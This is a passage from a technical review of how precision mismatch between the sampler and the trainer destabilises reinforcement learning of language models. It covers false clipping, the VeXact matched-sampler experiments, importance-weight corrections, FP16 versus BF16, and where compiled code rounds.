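An error shared by all the scores cancels out. The error in a very probable token's score also mostly cancels, because that token dominates the weighted average in the second term. A rare token contributes almost nothing to the average, so the error in its score remains. At step 50, Hugging Face measured a typical gap of about 0.02 for tokens with log-probabilities above −5, about 0.1 for those near −10, and between 0.5 and 1.0 for those below −20.

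The token that ends a response was common and had a comparatively small gap. Hugging Face inferred that the model could still learn to make stopping more likely, but that it had trouble making the alternatives less likely.

### Measuring improvement in the deployed policy

The reward curve showed that the model was not learning, but not whether the optimiser was failing to move the policy or moving it in the wrong direction. Hugging Face therefore measured how each update changed the BF16 version of the policy, which is the version that generates the responses:

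$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(A_t)\,\big[\log\pi^{\text{BF16}}_{\text{after}}(y_t)-\log\pi^{\text{BF16}}_{\text{before}}(y_t)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The measure is positive if tokens with positive advantages became more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The average was +0.00128 per step with a BF16 trainer and +0.00023 with an FP32 trainer. The average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was almost the same, at 0.0156 and 0.0167. The net improvement was therefore about 8% of the total movement in the BF16 run and just over 1% in the FP32 run. The FP32 run changed the deployed policy about as much as the successful BF16 run did, but its changes had little relation to the advantages.

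These results were consistent with distorted advantages, but the distortion seemed too small to explain them. The gap changed the effective advantages by only about 8% on average. Hugging Face also computed the gradient in four ways, with or without the gap in the ratio and with the backward pass in BF16 or FP32. Without clipping, the gradient with both errors pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient with neither, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means identical directions). The errors from the ratio and the backward pass partly cancelled.

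The gradient that the optimiser actually used, which included clipping, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55 to a clean gradient. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the clean gradient here used no probability ratio at all, so some of the drop could reflect legitimate clipping and real policy change. Even so, the drop pointed to clipping, which the earlier analysis had left out.

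### Removing the gap from the ratio

Hugging Face next changed the ratio while keeping the FP32 backward pass. One run fixed the ratio at 1, which removes both parts of the split. Another computed the ratio from the second BF16 pass, which removes the gap but keeps $\alpha_t$ and clipping.

| Trainer's arithmetic | Ratio | Learned? | Improvement per step | Highest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
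| BF16 | Ordinary | Yes | 0.00128 | 0.8 |
| FP32 | Ordinary | No | 0.00023 | 0.3 |
| FP32 | Fixed at 1 | Yes | 0.00443 | 8.5 |
| FP32 | From the second BF16 pass | Yes | 0.00366 | 1.5 |

The KL divergence measures how far the current policy had moved from the one that generated the responses. Both changes restored learning, which ruled out the FP32 backward pass as the cause. The run with the BF16 ratio is the more precise test because it removed only the gap. Fixing the ratio at 1 also removed the limit on policy change, and the policy moved much further in that run.

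Once the gap no longer entered the ratio, its size did not affect training. In the two repaired runs, the average gap reached 9.0, compared with 0.08 in the failed run. The gap grew because these models became almost certain to stop, which made every other token improbable, and improbable tokens have large gaps.

These runs showed that the gap caused the failure through the ratio. They could not show how, because the ratio both multiplies the advantage and determines whether a token is clipped, and removing the gap corrects both effects.

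### Disabling clipping

To distinguish the two explanations, Hugging Face kept the gap in the ratio but set the clipping width $\varepsilon$ to 10, so that almost no tokens were clipped. If distorted advantages were the cause, this run should also have failed, because the gap still multiplied every advantage.

The model learned in this run. Its average reward over the last five steps ranged from −44 to −23, about the same as with a BF16 trainer (−44 to −28) and far better than in the failed run (−118 to −92). Net improvement was 7.8% of total movement, compared with 7.9% for the BF16 trainer. The distortion was still present, so it could not have been what stopped the model from learning in the failed run.

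Two further runs used the clipped value as a fixed weight on each token's log-probability. In an ordinary clipped loss, a token beyond the limit contributes a constant, which has no gradient. Here such a token kept its gradient, with its weight held at the limit, and the model learned in both runs.

Hugging Face also cites a less convincing measurement against the first hypothesis. If the gap had been inflating positive advantages, the average clipped weight per token should have been higher in the failed run. It was −0.238, compared with −0.258 in the BF16 run. Hugging Face treats the two as identical, although the small difference is in the predicted direction. The measurement also could not have detected the real problem, because a clipped token keeps its value in the loss even when its gradient disappears.

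### How the gap triggers clipping

Hugging Face calls this mechanism phantom clipping. The token in the earlier example has a gap of 0.25 and a ratio of 1.28, which exceeds the usual upper limit of 1.2 even though the policy has not changed. If the token's advantage is positive, the trainer sets its gradient to zero, just as it would if training had already made the token 28% more likely.

If the ratio is above the upper limit, a token with a negative advantage keeps its gradient. A log-probability gap of −0.25 gives a ratio of 0.78, which is below the lower limit of 0.8, so a token loses its gradient if its advantage is negative and keeps it if its advantage is positive.

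Hugging Face calculated each token's ratio with and without the gap. A token counted as falsely clipped if its ratio was outside the limits only with the gap. At step 5, the gap falsely clipped 17.2% of tokens, while real policy change clipped only 0.4%. At step 30, the figures were 23.7% and 9.5%.

The share of tokens that lost their gradient may have been smaller, because the stated criterion does not mention the sign of the advantage. A token above the upper limit loses its gradient only if its advantage is positive, and a token below the lower limit only if its advantage is negative. Hugging Face's estimate that the gap removes about 18% of the gradient signal has the same problem, since it counts all tokens with a gap beyond ±0.2. If the sign of the advantage is unrelated to the gap, only about half of those tokens would be clipped. The figures also seem to vary between runs, since only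 13.3% of tokens at step 10 of the diagnostic run had a ratio error of 10% or more.

Training stalled even though most tokens kept their gradients. Hugging Face attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy barely improved, so the sampler kept producing similar responses and the same kinds of token kept losing their gradients.

One-sided clipping may also have contributed, although Hugging Face did not test this explanation. When the gap pushes a token's ratio above the upper limit, training can only lower the token's probability, and when the gap pushes the ratio below the lower limit, training can only raise it. In both cases, the remaining gradient moves the FP32 probability back towards the value that the sampler recorded, which can shrink the gap without improving the policy.

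False clipping did not make learning impossible. With a learning rate ten times higher, the same combination of formats did learn.

### Why supervised training tolerates the gap

The same difference between FP32 and BF16 exists in ordinary supervised training, where it rarely causes trouble. There the model learns to predict the next token of a fixed text, and the loss is the average negative log-probability:

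$$L^{\text{FP32}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\log\pi^{\text{FP32}}(y_t)=L^{\text{BF16}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\beta_t$$

The average gap is subtracted from the loss, so a gap of −0.0105, as in the failed run, raises the reported loss by 0.0105. If the gap were the same for every token and stayed constant as the weights changed, it would not affect the gradient. In practice it varies, so the gradient changes by the average of $-\nabla\beta_t$, which Hugging Face expects to be small because most of the errors cancel.

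Every token also keeps the same weight, $1/N$. A token with a gap of 0.25 still contributes to the gradient because the loss contains no ratio to limit. The training text is fixed, so a poor update does not make the next batch worse.

Hugging Face concludes that the failure needs three conditions: a ratio between values computed at different precision, a clipping rule that uses this ratio, and training data that depend on the deployed policy. It argues this from the formulas, without a supervised run for comparison. The cosine similarity above 0.95 that it cites in support came from the reinforcement learning run with clipping left out.

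The first condition does not hold if the trainer recomputes the denominator with its own arithmetic, because the numerator and denominator then have similar rounding errors, which largely cancel.

### Fixes and limits

By default, Hugging Face recommends running the trainer's arithmetic in BF16 while keeping FP32 master weights, and TRL's documentation now lists BF16 arithmetic as the default. Hugging Face prefers FP16 in both programs where the hardware and software support it. If the trainer has to use FP32, computing the ratio from a second BF16 pass also works, but it requires one extra forward pass per step.

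Gao and Gao (2026) object in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that matching the precision makes the trainer agree with a copy of the weights that lags behind the master weights.

The other fixes loosen the constraint on policy change. The KL divergence over the last five steps shows how much further the policy moved:

| Method | KL divergence over the last five steps |
|---|---|
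| BF16 trainer, ordinary clipping | 0.15–0.53 |
| FP32 trainer, clipping width of 10 | 0.24–1.17 |
| FP32 trainer, clipped value as a fixed weight, centred on zero | 3.10–5.78 |
| FP32 trainer, clipped value as a fixed weight | 8.71–15.93 |

The last method also got the highest rewards, between −11 and −8. This is unsurprising because the best policy on this task is to abandon normal text and stop immediately, so a large policy change does no harm. Hugging Face warns that training without a limit on policy change could become unstable on harder tasks, especially where the model can exploit the reward.

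An experiment by Li, Zhou and Lan supports this warning. They trained a model of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number, and used a sampler with weights rounded to 8 bits. After 40 steps, test accuracy was 26.2% with clipping and 0% without it. Their denominator came from the trainer, so the sampler's rounding error did not directly trigger clipping, which was instead limiting real policy change.

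Hugging Face studied one small model on one artificial task for 100 steps, and did not report how much the results vary between random seeds. The cause was unusually easy to trace because the best policy was known and the reward was exact. Using an FP32 trainer with a BF16 sampler produced an unusually large gap between the two programs. At step 3, 13.5% of tokens were clipped in the failed run, compared with 1.0% when both programs used BF16. False clipping is therefore probably much rarer when both use BF16, which is the more common set-up.

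## A controlled test of rounding as the only difference: the VeXact experiments

Most failed training runs are harder to diagnose than Hugging Face's. When the reward collapses on mathematics problems, the cause may be too high a learning rate, a faulty reward, reward hacking or the mismatch between sampler and trainer. These causes can produce similar reward curves.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the mismatch by reporting that vLLM and FSDP gave different probabilities at identical weights. They improved training by adding a correction, but a correction also changes the size of the updates, so the improvement does not show what was wrong before.

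In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026), a ByteDance team built VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM under the same training settings. A VeXact run serves as a zero-mismatch reference, so if it also collapses, something other than the mismatch caused that collapse.

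### Making the sampler match

The ByteDance team traced the disagreement between ordinary samplers and FSDP to kernels that lack batch invariance and to differences in the model code. The code differs partly because samplers rely on kernel libraries that do not work for training.

VeXact runs the same Hugging Face model code as the trainer and loads its own kernels into FSDP at the start. These kernels are batch-invariant and include new ones for normalisation and mixture-of-experts layers. In attention, VeXact computes the sum over earlier tokens without splitting it, whereas Thinking Machines Lab split it into fixed-size pieces.

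VeXact removes disagreements between vLLM and the trainer, such as one observed with Qwen3-8B. On a competition problem, vLLM always chose the most probable token and wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The trainer gave most of these tokens nearly the same probabilities, but after "states" it gave a 56% probability to a colon and a blank line. In a training run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gaps in a batch were close to 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability.

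A matched sampler removes every difference between the two programs, including those caused by software faults. Yao and colleagues saw tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, which ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences in raw scores. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were small and bounded, as expected from BF16 rounding. Mixture-of-experts models also had a few very large differences, which grew when the two programs selected different sub-networks, so VeXact's dense runs are the cleaner test of rounding.

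### Training without a probability ratio

The first experiments used REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, which makes one update per batch and uses no probability ratio or clipping. The false clipping that Hugging Face found therefore cannot occur, and only the gradient bias from the mismatch remains.

The larger run trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the model improved at first, then declined after step 280.

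| | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation reward (AIME 2024) | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The validation test has only 30 problems, but the training reward, computed on batches of 512, diverged in the same way. The gradients also became unstable in the vLLM run. In a smaller experiment with the dense Qwen3-1.7B, reward and gradients were also unstable under vLLM, and training was much steadier under VeXact.

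According to the ByteDance team, mismatch was the only difference between the paired runs. This is true only if FSDP used the same kernels in both, which the team does not specify. If FSDP used its ordinary kernels in the run with vLLM, the trainer's rounding also differed. That difference is unlikely to explain the instability, at least for the small model, because in later experiments corrections for the mismatch restored stable training while vLLM still generated the responses.

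### The GRPO runs

The ByteDance team next trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, drawing eight responses per prompt and making four updates from each batch. They compared VeXact with two vLLM runs that took the denominator of the probability ratio from different sources.

- With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93.
- With vLLM and a denominator recomputed by the trainer, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610 and was close to zero after step 1,665.
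- With vLLM and the probabilities that the sampler had recorded, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse to zero.

In the recomputed run, the reward was falling long before the gradients spiked. The recorded run had no comparable spike in its loss. An engineer watching only for such spikes would have missed the early decline in reward in both runs.

The main GRPO runs used random seed 42, and the appendix adds seeds 43 and 44, a second dataset and Llama-3.2-1B, a model from another family. VeXact remained stable across the seeds and was more stable than vLLM on the second dataset. These results are better evidence than the single pairs of runs from Thinking Machines Lab and from Xin and colleagues. However, all the tasks were mathematical, and the repeated runs used small models.

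### Why other runs survive

Mismatch does not always cause a collapse. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 800 steps with a sampler rounded to 8 bits. Training remained stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy. The mismatch in this run should have been larger than the one between BF16 vLLM and FSDP, yet a closely related model had collapsed in the ByteDance experiment. The two studies used different data and training settings, so we cannot tell from this comparison which condition kept the run stable.

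Marek and Ryabinin often struggled to find realistic mismatches severe enough to separate the best correction methods in short experiments. They suggest that the harm accumulates, so a mild mismatch needs more steps to cause a collapse. When they added artificial noise to the sampler's weights, one method collapsed at step 160 under the mildest noise and at step 20 under the strongest.

A short run may therefore give little reason to accept slower training in exchange for exact agreement. In *IsoExec*, Jiang (2026) describes another matched system, which trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 50 steps. Each step took 25% longer, and the reward did not improve meaningfully. The larger VeXact experiment would also have shown no obvious problem by step 50, because the vLLM run was still improving.

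### Recomputed and recorded probabilities

Let $\mu$ be the sampler's policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's policy at the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's policy after some updates. The two versions of GRPO use different ratios for the sampled token:

$$\rho^{\text{recomputed}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\qquad \rho^{\text{recorded}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\rho^{\text{recomputed}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

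Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, treats both recomputing the probabilities and using the recorded ones as valid, provided the rest of the loss is consistent with the choice. Recomputing them takes an extra forward pass and requires $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ as a separate importance weight. Using the recorded probabilities avoids both, but a single ratio then has to correct for the mismatch and limit policy change.

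The failed run with recomputed probabilities left out the importance weight. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 10%, but the sampler draws it 12% of the time. Each appearance should then count for 10/12, or about 0.83. Without the weight, each appearance counts fully, and the ratio does not show the error. According to verl's documentation, treating the recomputed policy as the one that sampled the tokens is an implementation mistake that leads to collapse.

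Marek and Ryabinin explain how such a small error can keep pushing the weights. For one position in a response, let $s_a=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$ be the direction that makes token $a$ more likely. The average update without a correction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[A\,s_a]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s_a]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(A,s_a)}_{\text{signal}}$$

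The covariance depends on which tokens led to better results, while the drift depends only on the average advantage at that position. If the sampler and the trainer agree, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s_a]$ is zero and the drift disappears. Otherwise, the drift moves the trainer towards the sampler where the average advantage is positive and away from it where the average is negative. Centring the rewards within a group does not prevent this, because a partly written response that is likely to reach a correct answer still has a positive average advantage.

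The pull persists because the sampler receives the trainer's new weights. If the sampler stayed fixed, the trainer would eventually match it, and the pull would be harmless. Suppose the trainer gives one of two tokens a probability of 50%, and a consistent error of 0.02 in the sampler's score raises this to 50.5%. If the trainer learns to match 50.5%, the same error raises the new sampler's probability to 51%. The gap never closes, so the policy keeps moving even if the choice of token has no effect on the reward.

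Recorded probabilities remove the drift from the average token update as long as no token is clipped. They do not correct for the earlier tokens in the response, which also came from the sampler, and they let the mismatch trigger clipping. Clipping was designed for the real policy change that old weights produce, not for rounding. In tests that used the sampler's recorded probabilities, Marek and Ryabinin found that training with PPO-style clipping did not collapse when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but did collapse with an 8-bit sampler.

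Jiang describes a more severe case from Fireworks, a company that hosts and trains models. In a run with the GLM-5.2 model, clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A matched run clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

### Why average divergence gave no warning

The ByteDance team tracked two common estimates of the KL divergence, both averages over tokens:

$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=(\rho-1)-\log\rho$$

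In the recomputed run, both stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell by more than half. The ByteDance team concluded that average divergence is not enough to detect the early stage of the failure.

The choice of ratio explains much of this result. These estimates used $\rho^{\text{recomputed}}$, whose numerator and denominator both come from the trainer. They therefore measure how far the policy moves while training on one batch, and they can stay flat however large the mismatch between trainer and sampler is. In the recorded run, where the denominator came from the sampler, both estimates rose noticeably.

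Averaging can hide a problem even when the comparison uses the right quantities. Positive and negative values of $K_1$ cancel. $K_3$ is never negative, but its average can still hide a few large errors. If one token in 1,000 has a log-probability gap of 1 and the rest agree exactly, the average $K_3$ is about 0.0007, the same as if every token had a gap of 0.038.

The text used to measure KL divergence also matters. In experiments with samplers with outdated weights, Li, Zhou and Lan observed collapses that a KL divergence measured on the sampler's own text did not detect. That measurement gives little information about the different text that the updated policy would write.

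### A shift that depends on the sign of the advantage

To find a more sensitive measure, the ByteDance team examined each unclipped token's contribution to the loss, shifted so that it is zero when the ratio is 1:

$$C(\rho)=-(\rho-1)\,A$$

The shift does not affect the gradient. A positive $C$ means the token's probability has moved against its advantage. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.03 has become 3% more likely when training should have made it less likely, and its $C$ is +0.03.

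The team computed $C$ with both denominators for the same tokens and averaged it separately for positive and negative advantages. With VeXact, the two versions were identical. With vLLM, the version using recorded probabilities stayed near zero, but the version using recomputed probabilities differed by the sign of the advantage, with a larger positive shift for tokens with negative advantages.

A simple identity helps to explain the first result. Averaged over tokens that the sampler draws, the recorded ratio is exactly 1:

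$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\mu(a)}=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=1$$

No such identity holds for the recomputed ratio when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ differ, so its average can move away from 1. The direction of this shift can depend on whether training rewards or penalises the response.

The separation shows that the mismatch differed systematically between good and bad responses, rather than averaging out as noise. The separation appeared while the average divergence still looked normal. But it does not show how much of the fall in reward came from this bias, because both developed in the same run.

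### Exploitation or misdirected updates

The ByteDance team proposed a stronger explanation for the recorded run, that "the optimizer exploits numerical artifacts in the trainer's forward pass". On this account, training makes weight changes that improve the loss the trainer computes but not the responses the sampler generates.

To test this, the team recomputed the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update. Over the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none in the matched run.

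The figure of zero is harder to explain than the 17.3%, because tokens share the same weights and an update for one token also moves others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, approximate the change in the log-probability of token $j$ after a small update as

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_j)\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\,\|g_j\|^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big)$$

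Here $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The first term has the same sign as the token's own advantage, but the sum over other tokens can outweigh it. Suppose $A_j=1$ and $\|g_j\|^2=1$, and three tokens from wrong responses each have an advantage of −1 and an overlap of 0.5 with token $j$. The bracket is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so token $j$ becomes less likely even though its response was correct.

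Tokens often move against their advantage in ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half of all tokens did so in a GRPO step. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that slightly less than half of the tokens with positive advantages and probabilities above 75% became more likely. Making the sampler and trainer agree exactly would not remove the interactions between tokens, so many tokens should also move the wrong way in a matched run.

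One possible explanation is that the test in effect compared the direction of change in the trainer with the direction in the sampler. A matched run would then score zero by construction. The ByteDance team describes the test differently, but too briefly to show whether this explanation is correct.

The mismatch can also distort the measurement. Suppose an update raises a token's log-probability by 0.002, and the trainer's value is always 0.01 below the sampler's. Comparing the sampler's value before the update with the trainer's value afterwards would show a fall of 0.008. The token would count as misdirected even though the update moved it in the right direction.

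Even if the 17.3% is accurate, it shows only that some updates missed their target. Exploitation would widen the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities in the direction of the advantage, so that rewarded tokens gained more probability in the trainer than in the sampler. The loss computed by the trainer would keep improving while the sampler's responses did not. Testing for exploitation requires the trainer and the sampler to evaluate the same tokens before and after each update.

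The updates in Hugging Face's failed run also did little to improve the deployed policy, but the cause there was false clipping. The ByteDance team did not report a run with wider clipping limits, so false clipping could have caused part of the recorded run's decline.

*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) comes closer to a test of exploitation. It tracks the part of the training objective that comes from distorted token weights:

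$$J=\sum_{i,t}A_{i,t}\,(\varphi_{i,t}-1)$$

where $\varphi_{i,t}$ is the weight on token $t$ of response $i$. When the experimenters deliberately distorted the weights, $J$ grew abnormally during training. They call this objective-level hacking. Growth in $J$ shows that the distortion affects training more and more, but the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe could also grow through feedback, without the optimiser having found a flaw that it can use to improve its objective.

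The VeXact experiments therefore give strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse, but much weaker evidence of exploitation. Misdirected updates explain the published measurements with fewer assumptions than exploitation does.

### Corrections that came close to the control

The ByteDance team then kept vLLM as the sampler and tested four corrections against the VeXact run. All four rejected whole responses whose mismatch score was too high. Two used only this rejection, with recorded probabilities in the loss. The other two also used truncated importance weights, which multiply each token's loss by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, capped at 2.

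Rejection worked better when the score compared $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with $\mu$, which isolates the mismatch, than when it compared $\pi_\theta$ with $\mu$, which also includes policy change. Combining the better rejection rule with truncated weights came closest to the VeXact run. The choice between $K_1$ and $K_3$ for the score made little difference.

The experiment does not show how much the truncated weights contributed on their own, because the combined methods also switched from recorded to recomputed probabilities in the clipped ratio. With that switch, the mismatch could no longer trigger clipping directly, which could itself have improved the result.

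As published, the rejection rule adds the mismatch scores of all the tokens in a response and rejects the response if the total exceeds 0.001. The threshold probably applies to the average per token. With $K_3$, a 1,000-token response with a typical gap of 0.01 would have a total of about 0.05, so the published rule would reject almost every long response. The average per token in this example would be 0.00005, which is below the threshold.

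Even when rejection works, it discards responses that may contain useful information. Without a matched run, engineers can see whether a threshold raises the reward but not how much of the damage remains.

Repeated control runs give a stricter standard for judging how close a correction comes to the control. Li, Zhou and Lan measured the KL divergence between independently trained copies of the same model and used it as a noise floor. Their control used an ordinary BF16 sampler, so it still had some mismatch. They then trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps with an 8-bit sampler.

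| Method | Distance from the control, in noise floors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 control | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| 8-bit sampler, no correction | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| 8-bit sampler, truncated importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% |
| 8-bit sampler, drift subtracted | 0.80 | 46.5% |

Both corrected models were about as close to the control models as the control models were to each other, so any remaining effect of the 8-bit sampler on the policy was too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

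## Number format and the place of rounding: FP16, BF16 and compiled code

Importance weights and rejection rules compensate for the disagreement between sampler and trainer, while other researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement itself. Qi and colleagues replaced BF16 with FP16 in both the sampler and the trainer. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) kept BF16 and changed only where the trainer rounds. Both changes prevented collapse, but the second barely reduced the average disagreement in some models.

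### What three more digits do

FP16's three extra significand bits make its spacing one eighth of BF16's. Qi and colleagues describe the extra precision as a buffer that makes the two programs more likely to produce identical results. For a single rounding, though, FP16 makes disagreements smaller, but also more frequent because a finer format has more rounding boundaries. Suppose the programs compute totals near 1 that differ by 0.0001 before rounding. The totals round to different values about 1.3% of the time in BF16 and about 10% of the time in FP16. When they do, the rounded values differ by 0.0078 in BF16 and 0.00098 in FP16.

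*Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that switching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from BF16 to FP16 reduced the average gap in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. This 7.7-fold reduction is close to the eightfold difference in the spacing between adjacent numbers in the two formats. Qi and colleagues compared whole responses of up to 32,000 tokens and found a mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16.

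Before training, the number format made little difference to the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues used. On AIME 2024, the model scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. Any large benefit from the format must therefore come from its effect on training.

### The cost of a narrow range

Loss scaling multiplies the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16, but it can make large gradients overflow. A factor of 65,536 raises a gradient of 0.00000001 to about 0.00066, which FP16 stores at full precision. The same factor raises a gradient of 1 to 65,536, just above the largest FP16 number.

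The right loss-scaling factor depends on the gradients, so training software adjusts it during the run. It raises the factor after a series of steps without an overflow. When an overflow occurs, it lowers the factor and skips the update. Checking for overflows across all the GPUs adds a synchronisation before each update.

Qi and colleagues acknowledged that overflow could be a problem in very large models but expected engineers to solve it. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports no skipped updates in a controlled FP16 run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But in preliminary tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on software engineering tasks, FP16 overflowed frequently even with a factor of 1,024, and every skipped update wastes the responses generated for it.

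### A test that every sound method should pass

A low score on an ordinary training set can mean that the method is faulty or that the problems are too hard for the model. Qi and colleagues built a dataset that removes this ambiguity. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, 40 times, and kept the 1,460 that it answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. The model already solves each of these some of the time, so a reliable method should bring training accuracy close to 100%. Qi and colleagues suggest 95% as a pass mark.

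They compared several methods in two training frameworks, verl and Oat, with eight responses per problem and four updates per batch.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | BF16 | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| The same, with truncated importance weights for tokens | BF16 | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
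| The same, with importance weights for whole responses, dropping responses with weights above 3 | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights only | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the stable BF16 method reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. When all the methods ran in FP16, the differences between them almost disappeared, which suggests that the more elaborate methods had mostly been compensating for the mismatch.

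FP16 also helped in other settings. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, training collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16 but remained stable in FP16. BF16 training of OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps. A 14-billion-parameter model learned much faster in FP16 than in BF16.

Qi and colleagues also varied the trainer's and sampler's formats separately. With a BF16 trainer, a more precise sampler delayed the collapse, and an FP32 sampler prevented it but made generation take nearly three times as long. Hugging Face had seen learning stall with an FP32 trainer and a BF16 sampler. The results are compatible because Hugging Face put the sampler's probabilities in the clipped ratio, whereas Qi and colleagues' GRPO runs used the trainer's.

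### Why the format is not the whole cause

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Later experiments support a weaker claim.

FP16 does not always prevent collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that switching to FP16 was not enough when they trained Qwen3 base models on a larger mathematics dataset. This is partly why they look for the cause in the optimiser.

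BF16 does not always cause collapse. In the *Relax* experiment, FP16 learned faster at first, reaching a positive reward after about 15 steps instead of 30, but both formats ended with similar rewards. More direct evidence comes from Nazemi and colleagues, who trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. BF16 training collapsed only when the vLLM sampler used the TorchInductor compiler's optimisations. Turning these off prevented the collapse and slowed each step by less than 2%. They saw the same pattern with Qwen3-1.7B and in every vLLM version they used, from 0.12 to 0.17.

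FP16 needed fewer steps than BF16 to reach a given reward even when the sampler and trainer agreed exactly, so some of its advantage must come from something other than a mismatch between them.

A finer format can also affect how varied a model's responses stay during training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained in BF16 lost most of the variety in its token choices. Training in FP16, together with a fix for rounded log-probabilities, reversed the trend. The experiment made both changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the format.

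### How compiled code moves the rounding

A compiler such as TorchInductor can fuse several operations into one kernel. Separate kernels write each intermediate result to memory in BF16, and the next kernel reads the rounded value. A fused kernel can keep the intermediate results in FP32 and round only at the end.

If $f$ and $g$ are consecutive operations and $R$ is rounding to BF16, the two versions compute

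$$R\big(g(R(f(x)))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\big(g(f(x))\big)$$

Both return BF16 numbers and may perform the same additions in the same order. They differ only in the extra rounding between $f$ and $g$.

This can matter a lot when $g$ subtracts two similar numbers. Suppose the intermediate results are 1.005 and 0.995. A fused kernel subtracts them in FP32 and stores the difference as about 0.0100. Separate kernels first round them to 1.0078 and 0.9961, so they get a difference of 0.0117, which is 17% larger.

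The rotary position encoding, or RoPE, contains subtractions of this kind. It tells the model where each token is in the text by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on the token's position:

$$(q_1,\,q_2)\;\mapsto\;(q_1\cos\phi-q_2\sin\phi,\;\;q_1\sin\phi+q_2\cos\phi)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are two of the numbers that represent the token in attention and $\phi$ is the angle. Uncompiled code rounds each product before adding or subtracting, while fused code rounds only the two final values.

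### Four combinations of compiled and uncompiled code

Ke and colleagues first tested compilation as a whole. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16 on the dataset from Qi and colleagues, with vLLM as the sampler and Hugging Face's model code in the trainer.

| | Trainer compiled | Trainer uncompiled |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampler compiled** | Stable | Collapsed |
| **Sampler uncompiled** | Collapsed | Stable |

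Both crossed pairs improved at first and then lost accuracy while the KL divergence between the two programs rose. The matched pairs kept high accuracy, although a small divergence remained because the programs still used different kernels.

The uncompiled pair rounds more often than any other combination, but it was still stable. Stability therefore does not require more precise intermediate results if the sampler and the trainer round in the same places.

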